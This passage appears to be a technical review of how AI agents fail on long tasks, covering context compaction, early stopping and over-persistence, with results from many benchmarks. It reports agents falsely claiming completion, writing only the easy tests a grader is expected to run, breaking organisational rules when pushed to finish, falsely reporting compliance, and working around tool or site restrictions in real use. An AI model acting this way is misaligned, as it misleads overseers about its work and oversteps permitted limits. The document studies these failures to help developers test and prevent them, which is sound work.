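The effect of compaction's timing depended on where the agent had stored its progress. On search tasks, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A coding agent's edits remain in its files, but a search agent's findings may exist only in the context. When Chen and colleagues removed the history and the summary from coding runs at the quarter point, the agent still succeeded 66.7% of the time by working from the files. In the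 expense task, the agent should write each discrepancy to a file when it finds it, instead of waiting until it has checked all 98 lines.

Summaries caused trouble both by leaving things out and by changing them. In failed runs where the summary had omitted something critical, agents repeated completed work 18 percentage points more often. Other summaries presented a guess as fact, more often in runs that ended early than in runs that used up their actions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the model adds its own plan to the summary and later cannot tell it apart from something it learned from a tool. The proposed remedy is to check each entry against the full history before discarding that history, and to delete unsupported entries.

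The harness must also compact the context at a suitable moment. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting until the context is nearly full leaves mistakes in place for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt unfinished work. In one search run, a summary made at a fixed interval erased four facts the agent had already verified. The paper instead proposes letting the model choose when to compact.

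### Other remedies in the harness

A harness can also discard old tool results or give parts of the job to sub-agents, which work in their own contexts and return only a summary. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods, including three forms of compaction. All seven raised average accuracy on three search benchmarks for both models tested, partly because agents with shorter contexts gave up less often.

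The best method depended on the model. Sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%, more than any other method. They were the least effective method for GLM-4.7, raising its accuracy from 51.8% to 57.5%, while compaction at a set length raised it to 60.4%. On the hardest benchmark, sub-agents also increased Qwen3.5's average number of tool calls from 22 to 57.

It can be better to keep unnecessary text out of the context from the start. Zeng and colleagues let models write code that called several tools and returned only the final result. With 128,000 tokens of data, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. They also tried compaction with three models, and it changed each success rate by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. If the receipts in the expense task are machine-readable, the agent could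 write a program that compares every receipt with the ledger and returns only the lines that differ.

If the problem is self-conditioning, the harness needs to remove earlier mistakes from the context. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, which let Gemma 3 12B continue accurately for longer. This works in the running-sum task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their previous total at every turn was less successful. It helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check. Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite or filter the wrong solutions before trying again, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

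The most thorough way to clean the context is to save the results so far and restart the agent with an empty one. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks this way and estimate that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, but the higher figure is its success rate on a single short task. If a long task is split into four such pieces and failures are independent, the chance of completing all four is about 74%. Splitting helps reliably only if something can check each piece, so that the harness can retry a failed piece before its errors affect the next.

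### Remedies in the model

Developers who use a model through a vendor can change the harness, but they can usually improve the model's own resistance to exhaustion only by switching models or turning on extended reasoning. Model makers can also train a model to handle long runs. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes compaction in training, so that the model learns to write summaries and continue from them. The reward comes from completing the task, and *RECAP* (2026) points out that this gives little information about any one summary in a run with several. *RECAP* adds a separate training signal for each compaction.

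Teaching a model to recover from its own mistakes takes more than showing it examples of mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to correct them, but found no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. Models often noticed their own error and then repeated it. The researchers attribute this to differences between the artificial errors and the models' real ones, which may explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has worked better.

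An agent can use one model to do the work and another to write the summaries. Chen and colleagues kept the working agent fixed and changed only the summariser, and the success rate ranged from 46.0% to 68.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second overall with 65.5%. It was also the best of the 12 summarisers on office tasks, with 56% to Claude Opus 5's 40%, although there were only 25 office tasks. A developer whose agent does well until its first compaction can therefore try a different summariser before replacing the agent's main model.

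## Stopping before the work is done

An agent that correctly checks the first 60 lines of the expense ledger and then stops has still failed the task. No error message appears, and the agent's report may look like a complete one.

### Recognising an early stop

An agent stops early when it leaves required work undone and part of its allowance unused. To recognise this, a tester needs a record of the work completed, the allowance left, and what the agent claimed in its last message. Suppose the harness allows 150 steps for the expense task, which takes 100 if nothing goes wrong.

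| Lines checked | Steps left | Last message | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 50 | The job is complete | Success |
| 60 | 88 | The job is complete | Early stop with a false claim |
| 60 | 88 | Lines 61 to 98 remain | Early stop, accurately reported |
| 60 | 0 | Lines 61 to 98 remain | Allowance used up |
| 60 | 89 | Line 61 comes next | Accidental end |

In the accidental case, the model's message described its next action but contained no tool call, so the harness treated the message as a final answer.

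The record of completed work has to come from the environment, such as a log of the files opened, because the agent's own count may be wrong. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, measure how wrong it is on tasks that ask for N items:

count error = |reported count − verified count| / N

An agent that reports 98 lines after checking 60 has a count error of 38/98, or 0.39. The PushBench benchmark also separates false completion, in which the agent claims to have finished before it has, from premature stopping, in which it ends the run without that claim or stops to ask the user a question. In real work, an agent can have good reason to pause and ask a question, so testers may want to count questions separately.

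### Larger tasks, earlier stops

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how agents' progress changes as a task grows. They built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and document publishing. Larger tasks contain more jobs of the same kinds, and later jobs depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a documentation task has 6 to 10 pages at the smallest size and 52 to 105 at the largest.

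The researchers measured each task's size by having a rule-based program complete it and counting the tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. The five size bands, with 210 tasks each, run from 64K (up to about 65,000 tokens) to 1M (up to about a million). The bands describe the amount of work, not the length of the context, which the harness compacted at around 200,000 tokens. Agents could make as many tool calls as the program had made, plus half the number it had made for business operations. An agent that tried to finish had to confirm that it wanted to end the whole task.

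The table shows the average share of individual goals completed, such as pages published or bookings made, and the share of tasks that met every requirement.

| Model | Goals completed, 64K | Goals completed, 1M | Tasks passed, 64K | Tasks passed, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
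| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |

Average goal completion fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen led DeepSeek by 5.4 percentage points on the smallest tasks but trailed it by 7.2 on the largest. Gemini completed more goals than DeepSeek on the smallest tasks but well under half as many on the largest.

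Only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed because the agent used up its tool calls, whereas 2,558 failed after the agent submitted a final answer. Liu and colleagues classed a failed answer as a clear early stop if less than 25% of the goals were complete and more than 50% of the allowance was unused. Clear early stops made up 2.4% of the failed answers on the smallest tasks, 15.3% on the middle size and 54.0% on the largest. On the largest tasks, they made up at least 36% of all runs, successful or not.

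Gemini was the most extreme case. In its failed answers at 1M, it completed a median of 1.2% of the goals and left a median of 96.1% of its allowance unused. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 17.1% and left 53.9% unused.

Agents also gave up more often on individual goals. After a failed check, they got the work to pass within seven more checks 87.9% of the time at 64K and 73.0% at 1M. The drop ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Grok to 22.0 for GPT. Even at 1M, only 2.3% of these goals failed all seven checks. Another 24.7% were still unsolved after fewer than seven, up from 10.4% at 64K. Nearly all of the decline in recovery came from goals that agents abandoned or had not returned to when the run ended.

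Runs also failed for reasons other than early stopping. In the finance setting at 1M, GPT completed 85.8% of the goals on average but passed none of the tasks. A tester who recorded only the pass rate could not tell these nearly finished runs from the ones Gemini barely started.

Early stops can also distort other comparisons. Runs with compaction completed 71.3% of their goals, compared with 37.0% for runs without it, after the researchers balanced the two groups by model, setting and task size. This doesn't show that compaction helps, because an agent that stops early may do so before the harness compacts the context.

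### Stopping after handing in work

Some tasks have no fixed finishing point, because the agent can keep trying to improve its result. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Each run's score is the best it achieves at any point. The agent chose to stop in 65.6% of runs, and the median such run had used only 32% of its time budget.

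| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Points gained per full budget of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 118.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 64.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 59.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained points fastest while they worked, but gained the least over the whole budget. Their rates were high partly because they stopped early, and progress is usually fastest at the start. But when all the models were compared over the same early period, from 5% to 20% of the budget, Gemini still gained points fastest and GPT-5.5 ranked third. A model that works well can therefore get a low final score because it stops too soon.

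Zheng and colleagues compared separate runs by the same model on the same task to find out whether agents stopped because they had nothing left to gain. When one run stopped, they looked at others with a similar score that were still going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, the equivalent gain was 7.2 points.

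Agents were more likely to stop soon after an improvement than after a long period without one. At the same point in the budget, each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement multiplied its odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. If something like fatigue or a lack of ideas had caused the stops, the pattern should have been the opposite.

Agents tended to stop just after submitting work for grading, and they seem to treat submission as the end of the job whether or not the work has improved. Once the analysis included the time since the last submission, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs.

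These comparisons show that a long stretch without progress is a poor explanation for the stops. They hold elapsed time constant, so we can't tell from them whether agents become more likely to stop as a run gets longer.

### False claims of completion

Stopping early does less harm if the agent reports what is missing, because someone can then resume the work. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) examined how often agents report this correctly. It simulated 47 real cases of patient advocacy, in which an advocate helps someone obtain medical care. An agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walking frame, get a prescription and order the frame. The agent could take up to 150 actions, and the prompt showed how many remained.

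Each of the 14 models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. In 1,053 of these, the agent failed to reach every required outcome. The agent ended 744 of the failed runs (71%) itself with required work still open, while 219 reached the action limit. In all but 3% of the runs it ended early, the agent had performed at least one operation that could advance the case.

Human or automated graders who relied on the closing messages could easily have missed many of these failures. Reviewers found 717 messages that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. The researchers left out the 34% of messages that described a mixture of finished and unfinished work. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures depend on how the reviewers read the messages, and the first two reviewers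 agreed only moderately before others settled their differences.

An agent can report the outcome correctly and still have skipped required work. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule, often by sharing a patient's information without consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but it both reached them and followed the procedure in only 52.5%. The record of completed work therefore needs to include required approvals and checks as well as the final result.

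The rate of false claims of success varies with the task. Vasudevan and colleagues cite work by Laksh Advani on simulated customer service, in which such claims made up 45% to 48% of failures when only the agent could act, but 3% when the customer could act too. On AutoLab, agents claimed completion in 86.7% of the messages they sent when stopping. In about a quarter of all these messages, they claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Another run by the same model did better in 24% of those cases, compared with 46% for other claims of completion. A claim that no improvement is possible is thus weak evidence that the agent should stop.

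### Misjudging the size of the task

*Lost in Context*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that leading reasoning models sometimes give up on problems they can solve. It calls this context anxiety, an informal term that needn't imply any feeling. The paper attributes the problem partly to models being unable to estimate how many tokens a task needs, and finds that they also work less efficiently when they appear to have little room. Models can learn other strategies for long problems, so the limitation may not be permanent.

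One of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on SkillHorizon is consistent with such a misjudgement. The agent had to publish 81 pages and could make up to 1,715 tool calls. It submitted a final answer after 11 pages and 172 calls, then confirmed its decision to stop. At that pace, all 81 would have taken about 1,270 calls, well within the limit. The harness had not yet compacted the context, so lost information can't have caused the stop either.

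Task size also seems to matter from early in the run. In the logistics setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 96.7% of the 16 bookings in each of the smallest tasks, or between 15 and 16, but only 0.4% of the 224 to 320 bookings in the largest, or about one. If the agent were equally likely to stop at every step, it should have completed about as many bookings in the large tasks as in the small ones. (It may have started others in the large tasks without completing them.) Something about the larger task made it stop sooner. One possibility is that it judged the whole job impractical, a reason GPT-5.5 sometimes gave in Arize's test with thousands of required words.

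The AutoLab results fit this explanation less well. When agents stopped, only 3.4% of their accompanying messages mentioned time, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of all runs. Few agents gave any sign of calculating what they had left, although a shortage of time is not the same as a shortage of tokens.

A developer can test for misjudgement by giving the model the same task with different stated allowances, all large enough to finish it. If the model completes more work when the stated allowance is larger, its estimate of how much room remains is probably affecting when it stops. Giving it the same work in smaller batches tests whether the apparent size of the job also affects when it stops.

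### Habits from training

Models may also have learned to stop early because training rewarded it. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a pattern seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent reasons about which tests the grader will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, and declares the task finished when they pass. It does just enough to satisfy the check it expects and leaves unusual cases untested, but it doesn't tamper with the grading or exploit a fault in it.

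In the expense task, such an agent might check that its list of discrepancies exists and has the right columns, then stop without opening the remaining receipts. Fu reports that this problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. This is an observation from someone who trains agents, not a controlled measurement. Fu considers the cause unclear.

Penalties for length could have a similar effect. Developers may deduct some reward for each step or token during training so that models don't waste time. Suppose a successful run earns 1 point and each step deducts 0.002. Checking the last 38 expense lines, at one step per line, then reduces the reward by 0.076. If the grader inspects only part of the work, checking those lines might raise the chance of passing by just five percentage points, which adds an average of 0.05. The agent therefore earns more on average by stopping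 at line 60. If the grader checked every line, the agent would earn more by finishing, because it couldn't pass otherwise.

Training could also teach a model to wrap up before its context is full. If the training harness had no compaction, every run that exceeded the window would have failed, and a hurried answer would have been better than none. The model might keep this habit even in a harness with compaction.

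When agents stop on AutoLab is consistent with a habit learned in training, where a run often ends when the agent submits its work. But the task's wording or the harness's design could also explain the timing. Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, which a developer who buys access to a finished model can't do.

### Failing to find the next step

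An agent may also stop because it can't find a way to continue. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this by giving two models a verified route to every required outcome. The share of runs that reached the outcomes and followed the procedure rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could carry out nearly all the work when given the route.

This is strong evidence that planning was the main difficulty in those cases, but it doesn't fully explain the false claims. A route shows both how to do the next job and which jobs remain. An agent that mistakenly treats the work as finished would benefit from seeing which jobs remain, even if it could already do each one.

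When the work is repetitive, it is less convincing that an agent stopped because it couldn't find a way to finish. After 11 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol had already carried out the procedure that the other 70 required, although some of those may have had more complicated dependencies. Similarly, an agent that has checked 60 expense lines can check the next one. If it stops there, a list of the remaining lines is more likely to help than a better plan.

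### Stops caused by the harness

Changing the harness can make a model stop early much less often. Liu and colleagues reran 50 of their finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeping the same tool-call allowances and medium reasoning effort.

| Harness | Tasks passed | Failed final answers | Allowance used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test harness | 9 of 50 | 38 | 3 |
| Codex | 42 of 50 | 8 | 0 |

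The pass rate rose from 18% to 84%. None of the five models passed more than 39% of all the finance tasks in the main harness, so the model with the lowest overall score would have looked like the best if the researchers had run only that model in Codex. The experiment doesn't show which change helped, because Codex let the model call the business tools directly, used its own compaction method and reached the model through a different service. The experiment also covered only one setting, in which GPT failed more often by delivering incomplete work than by stopping with little done.

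Zheng and colleagues sorted 443 AutoLab stops by their final message and found that about 11% were accidents rather than decisions to stop. In 5.0% of cases, the agent announced a next step and the run ended. In 4.3%, it wrote a tool call as ordinary text, which the harness could not execute. In 1.6%, it waited for approval although no user was present. A harness could detect many of these cases and send the model a short message that the run is still open.

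Accidental stops account for only a small part of the problem on AutoLab, and asking for confirmation did not prevent the early stops on SkillHorizon. The two benchmarks require different work from agents, so the causes may differ too. On SkillHorizon, agents may be misjudging the size of the task, which would fit the growing share of runs they barely start. On AutoLab, a habit of finishing after a submission is a more likely explanation.

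### Keeping track of what remains

Rejecting the final answer until the work is complete isn't enough if the agent loses track of its progress. Cai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 on tasks that required a set number of items. In one group of tasks, agents had to find 10 to 100 files or other items in software projects, and in the other they had to complete 3 to 20 small data jobs. The table gives the range of success rates across the models and two agent frameworks.

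| What the harness did | Finding items | Data jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the agent's decision to stop | 3–31% | 0% |
| Refused to end the run early | 3–47% | 0% |
| Also tracked progress and redirected the agent | 69–78% | 25–50% |

Blocking early stops helped little because many agents kept repeating work. With GPT-4.1 in one framework, 61% of the ordinary item-finding runs ran out of steps and 8% stopped prematurely. With GPT-5.4 in the same framework, 58% stopped prematurely, but blocking those stops raised success only from 17% to 22%. The agents needed to spend the extra steps on items they had not yet found.

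Besides displaying a list, the tracking harness removed duplicate submissions, moved repeated searches on to new pages and returned agents to unfinished jobs. Some of the improvement therefore came from software doing part of the agent's work. In a test with GPT-4.1, removing duplicates alone was no better than refusing to stop, while the full system raised success from 31% to 72%.

Commercial agents also had trouble with larger counts. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each found 50 items in seven of nine tasks, but 100 in only three. Telling them to keep a checklist did not change either result. These models are no longer the latest, and nine tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests a reminder in the prompt is a poor substitute for a count the harness maintains.

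On open-ended tasks, a harness can start a new run when the agent quits and keep the best result from all attempts. Zheng and colleagues estimated the benefit by replaying recorded runs. With the same total time budget, restarting added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. GPT-5.5, which tended to stop earliest, gained 13.4 on AutoLab. Also restarting runs that had gone a long time without improvement made the results worse. The estimate depends on agents behaving the same way with less time available, which only new runs could confirm.

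When the harness returned the last attempt instead of the best one, restarting scored 7.7 points lower than a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 points lower on FrontierSWE. Restarting is also less suitable when the agent takes actions that can't be safely repeated.

For the expense task, the harness could keep a table of all 98 lines and mark each one when the agent records a comparison for it. If the agent tries to finish after line 60, the harness can return lines 61 to 70 as the next batch. It should accept "receipt missing" as a valid result and let the agent report that it can't continue, since forcing it to keep going is also risky.

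## Continuing when the agent should stop

A harness that rejects unfinished answers can keep an agent working when it would have stopped too early, at line 60. It can also cause over-persistence, where an agent continues even though the task is finished, impossible or blocked by a rule. In the expense task, the agent might keep adjusting a correct list until it introduces an error. It might search for a receipt that doesn't exist instead of reporting it missing. Or it might open a folder it has no permission to use because the last few receipts are there.

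### When the work is already finished

Training on longer examples can teach an agent to recover from errors, but it may also teach the agent to keep changing work that is already good. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained four versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's runs on command-line tasks. The four versions learned from roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens of each run, respectively. Each version attempted every task in Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, eight times.

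| | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens hardly changed the total number of successes, because the model gained 18 on 11 tasks and lost 19 on 13 others. On one task, the agent had to repair a software build that always failed at first, so every success required recovery. Successes on that task rose from three in eight to seven in eight.

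The 16,000-token version was less reliable on some tasks that the 8,000-token version had mastered. For example, the 8,000-token version solved a web-scraping task in all eight attempts, while the 16,000-token version solved it in five. In some of the failures, the agent wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then broke the program or got stuck making corrections. Across all tasks, the 16,000-token version's successful attempts also took longer, averaging 12.7 rounds of interaction compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token version.

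Over-persistence can't explain all of these losses. The 12,000-token version solved the web-scraping task only three times, although its runs were no longer than those of the 8,000-token version. With eight attempts per task, differences of one or two successes could also be due to chance.

Dang and colleagues improved the results with a second stage of training, which started from the 8,000-token version and used longer stretches of some of the runs. Training on the 75% of runs whose later parts the model predicted best raised the number of successful attempts at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. Training on a random 75% gave 122 and training on all the eligible runs gave 123, so the selection accounted for little of the improvement.

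The work may also be finished before the agent begins. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents could add tests or comments but should have left the program's code alone. The five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often two of them correctly left the code alone:

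| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two prompts (79.5% and 81.0%), but it left the code alone more often when the prompt presented doing so as acceptable. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort made no significant difference.

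The most successful prompt also made agents more likely to do nothing when work remained. On 150 bugs with an incorrect fix in place, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly changed nothing in 81.3% of runs with the prompt, up from 70.7% without it, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6%, up from 77.3%. The agents had trouble telling a good fix from a bad one, and the prompt made them more likely to accept either. A developer who adds such an instruction should test it on both finished and nearly finished work.

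### When the task can't be done

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent can complete one task in each pair. The other is identical except for a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question, such as a missing tool, contradictory records or a tool that fails during the run. Some of the changed tasks are impossible, while others lack information that the user could supply.

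An agent passes a pair only if it acts in one task and holds back in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, therefore scores zero. One that ignores the content and chooses at random passes at most 25% of pairs on average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
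| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

A model's ability to do a task is a poor predictor of its ability to recognise when not to do it. If the two abilities were independent, the average model would pass about 48% of pairs (80.6% × 59.1%), which is close to the actual figure. Newer models were not consistently better at holding back. The Claude and Gemini families improved by 13 and 22 percentage points across generations, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

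Pass rates varied widely with the reason for stopping. Models passed 67% of pairs on average when the change was a missing tool, but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7% of the missing-tool pairs but only 49.2% of those in which a tool failed during the run, so a model can be good at recognising an impossible task at the start and still carry on after a tool breaks. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, at 75.4% and 76.1%.

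Agents often carried on despite having enough information to know they should stop. In 74% of failures where the reason to stop emerged during the run, the agent had already seen it in a tool result. Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change data than when the task only involved reading it.

An agent that holds back too late can do as much harm as one that never holds back. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and explaining afterwards could not restore the booking. In another 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they avoided the harmful action but neither refused clearly nor asked a question, so the user would not know what had gone wrong.

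These scores depend on tasks written by language models and replies graded by another model, although three human reviewers each rated at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. The scores also don't measure how long an agent takes to give up. An agent that looks for a receipt for 50 steps before reporting it missing gives the right answer but takes more steps than necessary. Concurrent work by Luo and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, measures how quickly agents stop on adapted shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks.

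### When finishing means breaking a rule

An agent under pressure to finish may break a rule it would otherwise follow. Unfinished-Bench measures the effect of this pressure. Lee and colleagues wrote its 97 scenarios, which are set in seven simulated organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. In each scenario, the agent can fully reach its goal only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim held for a fraud review. The user has no authority to lift the rule, and nobody with that authority is available. The agent should do the permitted part of the work and report the rest. Agents broke rules in documents far more often than rules stated by the user.

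Twelve open models attempted every scenario with and without persistence. In the persistent runs, the prompt instructed the agent to keep working until the task was complete. If the agent stopped before reaching the goal, the harness sent a message telling it to continue, up to six times. These messages stated that they did not come from the user, so the agent had no reason to read them as permission. A program then checked whether the agent had changed anything the rule protected.

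Persistence raised the average violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents, and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules stated by the user. The models fell into two distinct groups. Without persistence, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. The table shows three models from each group. Its last column comes from a third version of the tasks, in which no rule forbade the action.

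| Model | Document rule: without → with persistence | User's rule: without → with persistence | Acted when permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% → 89.7% | 12.9% → 15.5% | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.8% → 82.0% | 12.4% → 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% → 80.9% | 1.5% → 12.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% → 14.4% | 0.5% → 1.5% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% → 1.5% | 0% → 1.0% | 89.7% |
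| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% → 1.0% | 0% → 0% | 94.3% |

Violations increased in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 of the increases were statistically significant. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fairly cautious model, violated document rules more than twice as often.

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the agent had seen the rule in a tool result before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. In one run, a research payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice, but released the payment after the harness told it to continue for the second time. When the user stated the same rule, the model did not release the payment after any of the six messages. The violation was less deliberate in 37 of 178 sampled cases across both rule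 positions, where the agent broke the rule by mistake or while running what it treated as a test.

Half of the additional violations happened before the harness first told the agent to continue, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them. In a separate test, the harness gave agents another turn without telling them to continue, and this significantly changed the violation rate in only one of the 24 combinations. The pressure to finish therefore seems to matter more than the extra opportunities to act.

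This is a problem for harnesses that prevent early stopping by sending agents a message to keep working. A safer message would say that "blocked by a rule" is an acceptable result for any item. Unfinished-Bench did not test such a message, but the bug-fixing experiment suggests that presenting inaction as a success can change what agents do.

Persistence also raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41 and more than tripled the input tokens, although the correct outcome was still a partial one. Users could not rely on the agent to admit a violation, since its final report falsely claimed compliance in 60 of the 178 sampled cases.

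The experiment used one harness and no proprietary models, and each model attempted each task once per condition. The persistence came entirely from prompts. A model trained to persist might behave differently even with a neutral prompt.

### When a low violation rate means failure to act

A model can have a low violation rate because it follows rules or because it rarely gets far enough to break one. GLM 5.3 took the action in 94.3% of runs where no rule forbade it, so its low violation rate comes from following the rules. gpt-oss-20b did so in only 63.9% of such runs and used none of the work tools in about a quarter of them.

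A model that often fails to act can also look more compliant than it is. Without persistence, gpt-oss-20b broke document rules less often than Gemma 4 31B. But its violation rate was 94% of the rate at which it acted when permitted, compared with 70% for Gemma, so the rule seems to have restrained gpt-oss-20b less. This comparison is rough because the permitted tasks differ slightly from the forbidden ones, but it is more informative than the violation rate alone.

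### Evidence from real use

Agents have also continued past limits outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways it should not have. In some cases it worked around a restriction on data or on one of its own tools, and in others it submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

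Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The report establishes that such behaviour occurs in practice, but a collection of examples can't show how often, or how much of it comes from pressure to finish.

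Training for persistence may have contributed to an earlier incident, which OpenAI described in August 2026. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks, and when they could not solve one, they increasingly turned to forbidden methods. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task can therefore end up breaking a rule.

Test results may still overstate the problem. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when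 it was incorrect.

In a benchmark, an agent might treat a blocked payment as a test of resourcefulness and look for a way around the block, although it would have stopped in real work. Violation rates from a benchmark are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a deployed agent will break rules. Developers can reduce the difference between test and deployed behavior by basing their tests on situations from their own work.

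### Testing completion and stopping separately

A single success rate can favour the wrong model, because most test tasks reward finishing. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks and should hold back on 100 of them. At the rates measured in *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash would fail 75 of the 900 tasks it should do and mishandle 56 of the 100 it should not, for 131 failures in total. Claude Opus 4.7 would fail 212 and mishandle 21, for 233 in total. Gemini would have far fewer failures overall, but Opus is the better choice if mishandling a task that calls for holding back does more than about four times as much harm as failing an ordinary one.

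Developers should therefore report the two rates separately and include tasks whose correct outcome is an honest partial result. The expense task needs only small changes to cover each case:

| Situation | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| All 98 receipts are available | A complete list of discrepancies |
| A correct list already exists | The agent checks the list and leaves it unchanged |
| The existing list contains one error | The agent corrects that error and nothing else |
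| Twenty receipts don't exist | The agent compares 78 lines and reports 20 receipts as missing |
| Twenty receipts are in a folder the agent may not open | The agent compares 78 lines, reports 20 as blocked and leaves the folder closed |

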